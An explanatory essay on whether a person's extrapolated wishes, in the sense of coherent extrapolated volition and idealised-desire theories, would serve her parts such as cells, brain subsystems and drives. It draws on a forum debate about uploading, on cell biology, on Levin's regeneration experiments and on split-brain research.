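# Whether a person's extrapolated wishes serve the parts that make up the person

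## What it means to extrapolate a person, and what counts as a part

To extrapolate a person's preferences is to work out what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better and had reflected for longer. Philosophers have used the idea to define what is good for someone. AI researchers later considered it as a possible instruction for very capable machines, because what people ask for in the moment may harm them. The extrapolated self is the hypothetical person this procedure produces, whose wishes then serve as the guide.

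A person also has parts, including cells, organs, brain systems with different jobs, and drives that often conflict. Some of these parts may have interests of their own, and what the person would want on reflection might not be good for them. In early 2024, people on a forum debated whether an AI carrying out one person's extrapolated wishes would leave any of her cells alive.

### Fred and the two boxes

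The usual illustration of extrapolation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a superintelligent AI ought to do. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

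Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what went wrong when Fred asked for box A. Fred would have been happier on opening box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond in it all along, and named box A only because he guessed wrong. And he would have chosen box B had he known the facts. Here the four agree, so nobody needs to decide which is fundamental. But the first depends on a feeling, the second on a later judgement, the third on the content of a desire and the fourth on a hypothetical choice. These differences start to matter when the supposed beneficiary is something other than Fred, such as a kidney. A kidney cannot regret anything or choose between boxes, so if some outcomes are good for it, they must be good on other grounds.

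In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code he would want a safe and beneficial AI to run. To answer, he would need years of study, new skills and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible future Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. "Spread" is unpredictability in the result. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with a man who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. The example of the two boxes is convincing because it has very short distance and no spread or muddle.

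The essay breaks the idealisation into steps. One is knowing more, which leads Fred to box B. Another is thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky also covers thinking better. His example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. A third step is being more the person one wishes one were. In the example for this step, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also shows that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With his hatred diminished, Fred would reject the plan and look back on it with horror, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

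People form their views among other people, so the extrapolation should also imagine Fred growing wiser in the company of others, not alone. Fred also has a say in which of his desires count, because the procedure includes a check on whether he wants a given desire included before working out what follows from his desires. Yudkowsky imagined doing all this with a model of a person's mind detailed enough to predict what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that mind, gave it a year to think, and watched its opinions over fifty years of growing up.

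Getting Fred to box B requires correcting a belief and changing nothing else in him, whereas getting him to spare Steve requires weakening a strong hatred. Few people would miss that hatred, but weakening it favours some of what is in Fred over the rest. Yudkowsky's later encyclopedia entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the steps for one individual to more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater reflectivity, by which he means self-knowledge and a degree of self-control. He acknowledges this issue in a parenthesis, where he says that self-control raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts".

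### The philosophers' version, and a quarrel over a name

Well before 2004, philosophers had tried to define a person's good by what she would want under better conditions. Peter Railton's essay "Moral Realism" (1986, reprinted in his *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003) begins with a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, which he calls subjective interests. He compares them to the sweetness of sugar, which depends on facts about the sugar, the taster and the surroundings. Similarly, whether a thing interests someone depends on facts about the thing, the person and the circumstances. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, as hindsight shows. If someone would wish she had never sought a thing had she known it better, her desire for it now is hardly a reason to count it as part of her good.

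Railton's remedy is to consult an improved version of the person. A 2007 blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, quotes the definition. It gives an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his body, psychology, circumstances and history. The resulting person, A+, is then asked what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual position. Asking what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, is meant to avoid the "conditional fallacy", the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a condition that itself changes the thing. Idealising a person does change him. For example, A+ knows every word of every language and has no use for a dictionary, but A may need one badly.

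A+ also knows everything there is to know about A's cells, but in Railton's account A+ uses this knowledge to decide what is good for A. Railton did not mean his definition to determine whether something could be good for one of the cells.

Richard Brandt's version does without an adviser. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for confronting the desire, vividly and repeatedly, with the relevant facts and with logic. (Other philosophers have since doubted that idealised desires can do the work that either man wanted from them.)

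The term coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) causes some confusion when applied to one person. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI carry out the CEV of humankind, and his essay defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. By that definition, the word "coherent" doesn't apply to a single person's extrapolated volition. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a forum post of May 2026, read the term this way and thought that personal CEVs did not exist. Other writers use it for individuals. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, posted a few weeks earlier, is about what one man would do with the world if he could make himself wiser and learn any fact he liked. Yudkowsky himself wrote in a 2008 comment that an AI running on one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of the result.

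Some of this is only a matter of labels, but one argument for the individual use is relevant here. If people are not unified agents, it seems arbitrary to speak of coherence between two people but never within one. If a person is a collection of parts, reconciling them is a small version of the problem Yudkowsky posed for humanity, whereas a single agent would have nothing inside her to reconcile.

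### Parts, and what might be good for them

Here, a part is anything that helps make up a person and might have interests. The literature discusses three kinds. Cells and organs are physical things with fairly clear boundaries, and biology describes what they do. Brain subsystems, such as the circuits that regulate hunger, consist of cells, but we identify them by their function in the brain. Subagents are parts of a mind that we can usefully describe as having goals, such as a drive or a persistent fear. Fred's hatred of Steve would qualify, and we can describe its goal without knowing where in Fred's brain it is located.

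These kinds of parts overlap. A man's fear of heights can be described as a subagent that affects how he plans his holidays, or as a pattern of activity in brain subsystems, which individual neurons produce. But one kind of part can end while another survives. Successful therapy, for example, may end the fear and leave every neuron alive. Asking whether an outcome is good for "the parts" is therefore not much use without saying which ones.

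There are at least three candidates for what counts as good for a part: survival, success and felt welfare. Survival means that the part continues to exist. Success means that it achieves what it aims at or does what it is for. A leg muscle in a plaster cast for six weeks survives but does almost nothing, so it does well on survival and badly on success. A white blood cell that dies while destroying bacteria succeeds but does not survive. Felt welfare is how things feel to the part itself, if they feel like anything. A fear of flying that keeps someone on the ground for forty years has survived and succeeded, but it is much harder to say whether the fear itself has felt anything, apart from what the person felt. A claim that a part has gained or lost can therefore be true by one of these measures and false by another.

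### A simple model

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, offer a toy model that makes some of this easier to handle. Their concern is that proposals for making an AI do what a human wants tend to treat the human as if she wanted one consistent set of things. In the model she consists of parts p₁ to pₙ with different goals, motivations or preferences; a model of the world, which the parts share; and an aggregation mechanism, Σ, which turns what the parts want into action in the light of the world model. One can write this as

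action = Σ(p₁, …, pₙ; M),

where M is the world model. Kulveit and Hadshar add that it is sometimes useful to represent a part as an agent and sometimes not.

A woman is deciding whether to go to a party. One part of her wants company and another wants sleep. She believes the party will end at ten, and Σ produces a compromise in which she goes. Then she learns that the party will last until two and that her lift home won't leave until then. She now stays in, although neither the parts nor the way she weighs them has changed.

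In this model, "extrapolation" covers several different changes. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes changes only M, while diminishing his hatred changes one of the parts. If Fred may exclude a desire, he can remove a part from the list that Σ works on, and if longer thought leads him to weigh his desires differently, that changes Σ. An extrapolation that changed only M would be fairly easy to defend to the parts, since each would pursue the same goal as before with better information. Better information can still turn the decision against one of them, as in the party example. But the procedure Yudkowsky describes changes much more than M.

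The model suits subagents better than cells. A liver cell doesn't share a picture of the world with the rest of the person, and it influences what she does only indirectly, if at all, when the liver fails and she feels ill. It might still have an interest in what happens to it. So a part can have a stake in a decision without being among the inputs to Σ, and for such a part the only thing to examine is how it fares.

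### The question, and what to compare

This suggests a way of putting the question that works for all kinds of part: is part *i* better off under the extrapolated self's choice than at the baseline, by a stated measure? The wording is this report's own. In symbols, the question is whether

wᵢ(E) > wᵢ(B),

where E is the outcome if someone carries out what the extrapolated self wants, B is the baseline, and wᵢ is the chosen measure of how well part *i* is doing. If the inequality holds, the choice serves the part. The question also assumes a faithful extrapolation, one that makes no error by its own standard. Otherwise one could blame any bad result for a part on a mistake about what the person would have wanted.

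Whether a part is better off depends on the baseline, the situation with which its outcome is compared. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and each cooks alone, which takes each of them 40 minutes a night. They decide to take turns cooking for both, which takes the cook 50 minutes, so each now spends an average of 25 minutes a night. Both save time, so this is what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. But if Ben had cooked for both of them every night before the change, the same arrangement would leave Ana with 25 minutes less a night. The result also depends on what is measured. If Ben is a terrible cook, Ana may save 15 minutes a night compared with cooking alone and still regret the change.

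A Pareto-optimal outcome is one from which no further Pareto improvement is possible, but it isn't necessarily a Pareto improvement on the starting point. In the flat, if the only arrangements available are the ones just described and only time counts, Ben's cooking every night is Pareto-optimal, because any change that saves Ben time takes up more of Ana's. Yet Ben is worse off than when each of them cooked alone. Kulveit and Hadshar list the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation as one possible meaning of "what she wants", and such an aggregation can likewise leave one of the parts with less than it started with.

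A baseline is harder to choose for the parts of a person than for flatmates. A red blood cell lives for about four months. If the baseline is the cell's condition today, every course of action leaves it worse off within the year, because it will be dead by then. Most courses of action make no difference to the cell if the baseline is instead what would have happened to it without any extrapolation. This second comparison is usually more informative because it isolates the effect of the extrapolated self's choice, but it requires a guess about how the person's life would otherwise have gone.

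Fred's two cases give different results on this test. Giving him box B when he would otherwise have got box A benefits whatever part of him wants a diamond, and it is hard to think of a part that it harms. In the Steve case, if the baseline is a Fred who keeps his hatred and acts on it, the extrapolated self's choice leaves the hatred worse off, both in whether it lasts and in whether it achieves its aim. The change is therefore not a Pareto improvement among Fred's parts, even though the extrapolated Fred would approve of it.

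## Would a person's extrapolated wishes keep her cells alive?

Fred's extrapolated wishes didn't protect his hatred, because the extrapolated Fred disapproved of it. Few people disapprove of their own cells, but that may not keep the cells safe. The forum debate of early 2024 was about someone who has nothing against her cells but destroys them because she no longer needs them.

### A bet about uploading

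ThomasCederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, argued in the debate that groups and individuals are completely different types of thing, so an AI that helps a group might be bad for the people in it. Another commenter doubted that the two were so different, writing that people work together to be a group in the same way that cells work together to be a person. The commenter also thought that people don't know what they want until they have deliberated with those they mean to live among, so nobody could extrapolate one person without extrapolating her friends, then their friends, and eventually everyone on Earth.

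ThomasCederborg used the comparison with cells for the opposite purpose. An AI carrying out the commenter's own extrapolated wishes, he replied, could kill every cell in the commenter's body. It might do so by uploading, which means transferring a mind to a computer, if the transfer kept no information about any individual cell. The AI would have worked as intended, and the commenter need not have felt any hostility towards cells. He allowed that a cell might be impossible to understand apart from other cells, as a person might be impossible to extrapolate apart from other people. But that wouldn't make the person's wishes good for the cell. (Nobody can understand a tapeworm without knowing about its host, and what is good for the tapeworm is still bad for the host.)

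The commenter offered to bet any amount that this was false in their own case. They described their cells as a work of art made by evolution, and themselves as a guest in the cells' society. They would not accept a future that lost the information in those cells. They hoped to have their cells rebuilt in another material, perhaps one without carbon, that would work at temperatures from 2 kelvin (about −271°C) to 310 kelvin (about body temperature) or higher. The rebuilt cells had to reproduce the originals' behaviour with high fidelity.

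A third participant asked whether the precise information mattered only because of its effect on the commenter's mind. This participant would be content with a simulated mind in a low-resolution simulated body, as long as the body felt about right and allowed roughly the same range of moods.

ThomasCederborg then conceded that he had been wrong about how the commenter felt, and that he might be very wrong about how most people see their cells or would see them on reflection. He still maintained that whether any of a given person's cells would survive is an empirical question about that person, so nobody can rule out by definition that every reasonable way of extrapolating someone ends with all of his cells dead.

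### The argument in steps

His argument can be set out like this:

1. A faithful extrapolation arrives at whatever the person would want under the stated idealisation, and nothing in that definition mentions her cells.
2. There could be someone who, under that idealisation, would want to live as an upload and give up her body, with no record of individual cells.
3. She could want this without disliking cells, because indifference is enough.
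4. Carrying out her wish would kill every cell she has.
5. An AI that carried it out would have done what she wanted, so the deaths would not point to an error in the AI or in the extrapolation.
6. Doing what an extrapolated person wants is therefore not guaranteed to be good for any of her cells.

The bet doesn't affect this argument, because step 2 needs only one possible person and the commenter is evidently not that person. The third participant is close to an example, at least judging by present wishes. Someone could still block step 2 by calling an extrapolation "reasonable" only if it leaves some cells alive. The guarantee would then hold by definition, but it would no longer be about what people would want. For each person, we would have to ask whether the approved extrapolation still matched her wishes.

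The uploading example is open to dispute because philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive it. If a computer running a copy of someone's mind isn't her, uploading kills her along with her cells, and a well-informed person who wants to go on living would refuse it. Another example supports the same conclusion without relying on future technology or a theory of personal identity. Suppose a woman and her small son are on a sinking ship, and the lifeboat has one place left. She wants him to have it, and no amount of information or reflection would change her mind. Anyone who carries out her wish lets all of her cells die, perhaps forty years before her body would otherwise have failed.

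ThomasCederborg also drew a stronger conclusion, that there is "no particular reason to think" a person's wishes would be good for any of her cells. The six steps don't support that. A woman who wants to stay alive and healthy has a strong reason to keep most of her cells supplied with oxygen and sugar, because she'll die otherwise. That is some reason to expect her wishes to be good for those cells, though it depends on circumstances that could change. In another comment he put the claim more modestly, as presumably true of at least some people, which is much easier to accept.

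The debate gives little idea of how many such people there are, because three participants on a forum with an unusual interest in uploading don't represent the public. The commenter who offered the bet suspected that their attitude was common among people less keen on transcending biology, and that it usually showed up as resistance to augmentation. But people may resist augmentation for reasons that don't require any attachment to cells, such as fear of side effects, religious belief, or doubt that the augmented person would still be them.

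Cryonics offers a little evidence that a person's extrapolated wishes might not keep her cells alive. Alcor, an American organisation, freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. In 2022, freezing only the head cost about $80,000, and the whole body cost about $120,000 more. People who choose the head alone give up most of their cells, trusting that someone will be able to regrow or replace the body. The price difference weakens this evidence, since some of them might have kept the rest if it had been free. Their choice also reflects what they want now, which may differ from their extrapolated wishes.

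### Wanting cells for what they do

The third participant's question, whether the cells mattered only for their effect on the mind, distinguishes valuing cells as means from valuing them as ends. Someone who values her cells as means wants what they do for her, such as moving her about, fighting infections and keeping her mood steady. Someone who values them as ends wants the cells themselves to continue, even if something else could do all of that equally well. Today people with either attitude behave in much the same way, because no substitute for a whole body exists.

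The difference can be written as a simple condition. Let *c* be the value to a person of what her cells do for her, *s* the value of what the best available substitute would do, and *k* the value she places on the cells for their own sake. Leaving costs aside, she keeps her cells if

c + k > s.

For someone who values cells only as means, *k* is zero, and she gives them up as soon as *s* exceeds *c*. For the whole body, *s* is currently so low that *k* makes no practical difference. But for some small parts of the body, a substitute is already better. Cataract surgeons, for example, replace the eye's clouded lens with a plastic one. Millions of people have this operation each year, and hardly any of them worry about what happens to the cells in the old lens. Most people's *k* seems to be small, at least for lenses.

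They may not feel the same about everything below the neck. A person might be indifferent to a lens, a tooth and a hip joint, one at a time, and still object to losing all of her living tissue, so her *k* for the whole body need not be the sum of her *k* for each piece.

Valuing cells as ends doesn't guarantee their survival either. If *k* is positive but modest, a good enough substitute still outweighs it. A woman who was fond of her cells might still choose an upload that offered a thousand more years of healthy life, even if she regretted losing them. The commenter who would bet any amount seems to have a different attitude, in which no benefit makes up for losing the information. That attitude requires either a *k* larger than any possible *s* or a rule that forbids the loss whatever the benefits.

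Better knowledge of the body could also raise *c*. The third participant didn't much mind slightly different moods, but might mind more after learning how much of a person's temperament depended on hormones from the gut. That would be a reason to demand a more detailed simulation of the gut, but not to keep the gut itself if a simulation could supply the same effects.

### Does a copy help the cell?

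The future the commenter hoped for might contain no living cells of the kind they have now. If engineers rebuild a body without carbon, the new components may behave as the old cells did, but the old cells will be gone unless someone keeps them alive elsewhere. The information in the cells could therefore survive even if the cells do not. Whether such a future serves the cells depends on whether preserving a cell's information benefits the cell.

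It is hard to see how an archive could serve a person's cells. Suppose a technician records the position and chemical state of every molecule in a liver cell, stores the file, and destroys the cell. The cell no longer breaks down alcohol or makes bile, so it has failed on both survival and success. If the cell had any felt welfare, the file doesn't continue that. The archive serves the person who wanted the information kept, and it might help someone rebuild the cell later, but until then the cell has gained nothing.

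A running simulation is a harder case, because it still does what the cell did. If the measure is the cell's success, meaning that its job gets done, the simulation may count. But a different liver cell could do the same job, and we wouldn't normally say a worker had succeeded because the firm found a replacement.

Someone may believe that she would survive uploading because the pattern of her mind would continue. She can consistently deny that her cells would survive, even if both she and they were simulated perfectly. The usual reason for thinking that a person could survive as an upload is that her memories, intentions and character would carry over, and a liver cell has none of these.

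Ordinary cell division makes the idea of survival even less clear. When a skin cell divides, it leaves two cells with nearly identical DNA and no dead cell. One could say that the original survives twice, or that it has ended and left two descendants. Biologists can usually avoid the issue by following the lineage, the line of cells descended from a common ancestor. A high-fidelity copy on a computer doesn't continue the lineage, because cell division didn't produce it.

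### The deaths that happen anyway

Most of a person's cells wouldn't live long even if she were never uploaded, so uploading is less catastrophic for them than it may look. An adult body contains about 30 trillion cells, and about 330 billion of them, roughly 1 per cent, die every day and are replaced. Most of those that die are blood cells, and most of the others come from the lining of the gut, where a cell typically lasts only a few days. Most neurons, by contrast, last as long as the person does.

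At that rate, a woman with forty years left to live would lose about 4.8 quadrillion cells, 160 times as many as uploading her today would kill. Uploading leads to fewer deaths because it prevents the births of all the cells that would have come later, so the lower number doesn't prove that uploading is kind to cells. Counting deaths is therefore a poor way to compare the two futures, though whether a cell that never exists has lost anything is a separate question.

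It is more useful to compare how long her present cells would have lasted without uploading. Her red blood cells, which live about four months, would lose about two months on average, whereas a neuron may lose forty years. If she waits to upload until she is dying, even the neurons lose very little. They lose much more if an AI could otherwise have kept her biological body healthy for centuries. How much uploading harms a cell therefore depends on what would have happened to it otherwise.

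Many of the cells that die each day also cause their own deaths. In apoptosis, a kind of programmed cell death, a cell activates enzymes that cut up its own proteins and DNA, then breaks into pieces that other cells absorb. Before birth, this process removes the tissue between the fingers. In the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, most of the developing immune cells called T cells die because they recognise nothing useful or would attack the body. If part of a cell's function is to die at the right moment, many of these cells succeed even though they die, like the white blood cell that dies destroying bacteria.

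Cells already die for the sake of the body in apoptosis, but that may not justify their deaths in uploading, because the evolutionary explanation for apoptosis doesn't apply there. The cells of a body carry nearly the same genes, so a skin cell that dies to protect the body helps preserve copies of its genes in the eggs or sperm. If the person uploads and leaves no children or stored eggs or sperm behind, the death of her cells does nothing for those copies and instead serves a mind that no longer depends on cells.

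Cancer can develop when mutations let a lineage of cells keep dividing when the rest of the body needs them to stop. The mutations often let the cells evade apoptosis too. The lineage may survive very well for a time at the expense of neighbouring cells, but it usually dies with the patient. One exception is the line known as HeLa cells, which began with cells that doctors took in 1951 from a cervical tumour in an American woman called Henrietta Lacks. She died later that year, and laboratories around the world still grow the descendants of those cells.

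A person who wants good things for all of her cells faces a conflict, because killing a tumour is bad for the tumour's cells and good for almost every other cell she has. Even the commenter who felt like a guest among their cells would presumably want their immune system to keep killing some of them. No set of wishes, extrapolated or not, could keep every cell alive, so a wish to protect them has to be about the cells as a population or about particular kinds of cell.

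### Does the body have values that the brain neglects?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that people working on AI pay too much attention to what brains want. He noted that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight, 1 per cent of its cell types, 0.5 per cent of its cells and 1.3 per cent of its organs. If organs could vote in proportion to any of these measures, the brain would lose. He also pointed out that many enthusiasts for uploading imagine emulating a whole brain but not a whole body, and treat the body as disposable once they have the mind.

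Miller bases his case on a comparison with a thermostat, which has a goal in the sense that it acts to keep a room within a certain temperature range. It can have this goal without feeling anything. The body has many similar mechanisms, which regulate blood sugar, temperature, acidity and much else. Evolution shaped them, and people are unaware of most of them. Miller calls their goals embodied values. Organs can't answer questions, so he thinks an AI would have to learn these values from evolutionary biology and medicine, perhaps with sensors that track the organs' condition.

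Sometimes these values conflict with what a person says she wants. A teenager with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today, while her heart rate and blood pressure are falling dangerously low. A student who has failed his classes wants to die, although the rest of his body is working to keep him alive. Miller uses such cases to ask whether an AI should simply do what the person says, and few people would think it should.

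But extrapolation already gives a reason not to. The teenager might well want to eat if she were free of her illness and understood what was happening to her heart. The student might want to live if he could see past the next few months. In Miller's milder example, a person wants doughnuts while her body needs leafy greens, and better information might be enough to change her mind. In all these cases, facts about the body can correct the person's wishes without giving the body any authority of its own. The cases support Miller's demand for detailed knowledge of bodies, but they don't show that an extrapolated person would neglect her own body.

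The conflict is more serious when a fully informed person still decides against her body, as someone terminally ill and in constant pain might. Miller accepts that an AI might rightly side with the brain in some such cases, and his examples include euthanasia, uploading and dying to save others. Every cell dies in these cases, so without an added rule for when the body should prevail, his proposal gives cells the least protection when all of them are at risk.

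The thermostat comparison shows that something can have a goal without having feelings, but few people think that turning off a thermostat wrongs it. Showing that a cell has interests in any stronger sense would take a separate argument. Miller was unsure whether bodies literally have values, so he polled his Twitter followers. Of those who answered, 35 per cent said that bodies do and 40 per cent said that they don't, though he noted that the poll was far from representative.

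Even if the body has values, they aren't the values of its cells. Miller counts the defence against cancer among the body's values, and that defence works partly by making cells kill themselves. An AI that promoted everything the body's mechanisms work towards would still let 330 billion cells die every day. A vote by cell count wouldn't represent the body's cells well either, because about four-fifths of them are red blood cells, which have no nucleus and can't divide.

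Miller also mentions the view of evolution in which the genes in the eggs and sperm last, and the rest of the body, called the soma, exists to pass them on. Biologists call this the disposable soma theory. An AI that took its goals from evolution in this sense would have a reason to protect a woman's eggs, but no reason to keep the rest of her cells alive once they stopped helping her genes to spread.

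## Whether cells, brain subsystems and drives have interests

If nothing can be good or bad for a liver cell, then uploading the person it belongs to does the cell no harm, and there is no wᵢ to compare across outcomes. People talk about what is good for a car engine without supposing that the engine has any stake in it. A part of a person might be like the engine, or more like a dog, for which things really can go well or badly.

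### Feeling, function and goals

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that a being has interests only if it is sentient, meaning that it can suffer or enjoy things. A stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, but a mouse does. By this test, a part of a person has interests only if the part itself can feel. The pain a woman feels from a toothache is no reason to think that her tooth feels anything.

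Few biologists believe that a liver cell feels anything, but the psychologist Arthur Reber and some others claim that all living cells are conscious. David Robinson and colleagues replied in *Cell consciousness: a dissenting opinion* (2024) that the claim lacks evidence.

Some environmental philosophers think sentience is too strict a requirement. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism is a "teleological center of life", meaning that its activity is organised towards staying alive and reproducing. An oak can do well or badly in this sense without feeling anything. Stripping a ring of bark from its trunk is bad for the oak, whether or not the tree is useful to anyone.

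Gary Varner's *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) ties interests to evolution. Roughly, an organism has an interest in X if it has an organ or subsystem that brings about X, and has it because bringing about X helped the organism's ancestors. By this definition, sailors who had never heard of vitamin C still had an interest in getting it. Can openers have functions, but the definition excludes them because they have no ancestors.

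Taylor and Varner wrote about whole organisms, and their accounts are awkward to apply to parts. On Varner's definition, a working kidney benefits the animal, but it doesn't follow that the kidney has an interest of its own. An amoeba does have interests, because it is an organism as well as a cell. If we treated a liver cell as an organism too, it would oddly seem to have an interest in living and also in dying when signaled to. The pumps in its membrane helped its ancestors stay alive, but its machinery for apoptosis evolved because it helped animals.

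Like the kidney, the brain circuits that regulate hunger work for the benefit of the animal, so the functions of brain subsystems don't show that they have interests of their own. Many drives don't even have an evolved function. Hunger has one and fear of heights probably does, but fear of flying didn't evolve to help our ancestors.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the subject of his 1987 book of that name, is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation. A woman playing against a chess program does this when she assumes that it wants to protect its queen, and she needn't know anything about its code. This approach fits Kulveit and Hadshar's remark that it is sometimes useful to represent a part of a person as an agent.

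This is the easiest test to pass. A chess program, like Miller's thermostat, can have a goal without benefiting from reaching it. Of the measures introduced earlier, function and the intentional stance can both define what counts as success for a part, but only sentience gives the part felt welfare.

| Part | Does it feel anything? | Does its function give it a good of its own? | Is it useful to describe it as having goals? |
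|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in a body | Very unlikely | Doubtful, because its function mostly serves the body | Sometimes, and more often for a tissue |
| Brain subsystem | Unknown; a whole hemisphere is the best candidate | Doubtful, for the same reason | Often |
| Drive | No sign of it, apart from what the person feels | Doubtful, and many drives have no evolved function | Often, though it may not plan |

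### Tissues that correct their mistakes

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has produced some of the best-known evidence for goals outside the brain. In 2012 he and two colleagues, Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams, disrupted the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had deformed faces, then measured the faces as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months the jaws and the arches that support the gills moved back towards their normal shapes and positions. The misplaced structures moved differently from normal ones, in ways that reduced the error. If each structure followed a fixed route, a jaw that started in the wrong place should have stayed misaligned.

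In a second experiment, published in 2017, Fallon Durant and others in Levin's group cut the heads and tails off planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. They soaked the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others became normal-looking worms. When the researchers later cut those normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces also grew two heads, although the treatment had not altered the worms' DNA. Levin interprets this to mean that the tissue stores a target for the body's shape in a pattern of electrical states, and that the octanol had disturbed the target.

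Levin uses "goal" in a practical sense. He has argued that we find out how much of a mind to attribute to a system by experiment, by seeing which description best helps us predict and control it. This view is close to the intentional stance, and he and Dennett defended it together in a 2020 essay, *Cognition all the way down*.

A sceptic can accept the results without accepting that goals explain them. In 2008 several laboratories found that reducing the activity of a single gene, beta-catenin, makes a planarian grow a head where its tail should be. Chemical signals therefore help determine which end gets the head, and an electrical disturbance that affected those signals might produce two-headed worms without any stored picture of a worm. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a more general objection in 2003. They called it a "mereological fallacy" to give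 a part psychological attributes that make sense only for the whole animal. They were writing about brains, but their objection surely also applies to saying that a jaw decides something.

Levin's best defense of describing tissues as having targets is that it suggests experiments, such as changing a worm's shape by resetting an electrical pattern without changing its genes. That is a good reason to use the vocabulary in a laboratory, but it doesn't make the outcome matter to the tissue. Similarly, assuming that a chess program wants to win can help us predict its moves, but that doesn't make losing bad for the program.

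Even if Levin is right, the goals he describes belong to organs, not single cells. Correcting a tadpole's face means rearranging many cells, and some may have to die for the jaw to reach its proper place. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that organs have goals than that cells do. And since a normal face is also good for the tadpole, they aren't evidence that an organ's goals conflict with the animal's.

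### Does a brain contain more than one mind?

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Beginning in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested such patients. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. When the experimenters flashed a picture of a spoon to the left of where a patient was looking, she typically said she had seen nothing. Yet she could pick out a spoon by touch with her left hand behind a screen.

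The two hemispheres of one patient, a 15-year-old known as P.S., seemed to want different careers. His right hemisphere could, unusually, spell words with letter tiles. When Gazzaniga's group asked what job he would like, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman, but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". This looks like two parties disagreeing about how to spend one life, but many teenagers with intact brains also have more than one ambition.

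Sperry thought that the split-brain operation left two conscious minds in one head. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether a shape had appeared and where, across the whole visual field. But the patients couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception but left a single conscious agent. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere can give the other subtle cues, for example by moving the eyes, and that each has some control over the hand on its own side. Two patients can't settle this, especially as some split-brain patients regain abilities over the years.

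It is also unclear what the operation would show about people who have not had it. If two minds are present afterwards, the surgeon may have separated minds that were already there, or may have divided one mind into two.

Most conjectures about hidden minds involve parts much smaller than a hemisphere. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (2022), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers the hypothesis that some subsystems of a brain have experiences the person can't access. Asking the person can't test this, because she would give the same answer whether or not it was true.

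The hypothesis can seem important even to someone who thinks it is almost certainly false. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that a human brain contains 10,000 conscious subsystems, each of which matters as much as a person. The expected number of these subsystems is then 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so in expectation they outweigh the person they belong to. If bigger brains contain more subsystems, the same arithmetic favours humans over other animals, which is why the organisation took an interest. It advised against acting on the hypothesis when comparing humans with other animals.

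Another difficulty with the parts of one person is that nobody knows what a hidden subject would enjoy. A subsystem that detects errors might feel worst on the person's best days, or it might feel nothing resembling pleasure or pain. An AI that wanted to be good to ten expected subjects inside a woman's head would not know what to do for them. If it made the simplest guess, that they feel better when she does, it would go on looking after her.

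### Do drives compete or take turns?

The dispute over drives is mostly about how much they can do on their own. Kaj Sotala argues in detail for subagents in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts he began in 2019. He uses them to explain, among other things, why people fail to adopt habits they know would be good for them. In his view, only some of a person's subsystems are convinced that the change is good, and the others can keep the old behaviour in place.

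A woman may decide to speak up in meetings but never do it. Perhaps her classmates laughed at her when she was eight, and part of her still predicts ridicule. If so, more arguments about her career won't help, because that part was never worried about her career. Speaking once to a friendly group and noticing that nobody laughs might help. Predictions like this make the intentional stance useful, and someone who blamed her silence on laziness might not have made this one.

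Critics with a background in neuroscience reply that agents are a poor model of mental parts. They argue that planning several steps ahead uses much of the brain, including the tightly connected network known as the global workspace, and that the brain can make only one such plan at a time. Goals do compete in parallel for control of this planning, but through fairly simple associations between actions and expected rewards. Once a goal wins, the whole person plans how to achieve it until another goal interrupts.

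A smoker throws away his cigarettes on Sunday night because he knows he will want one on Monday. According to the critics, the smoker himself outwitted his craving while his wish to quit was stronger, though it may look as if the wish did so. On Monday, when the craving is stronger, he may use the same ingenuity to search the bins for a cigarette.

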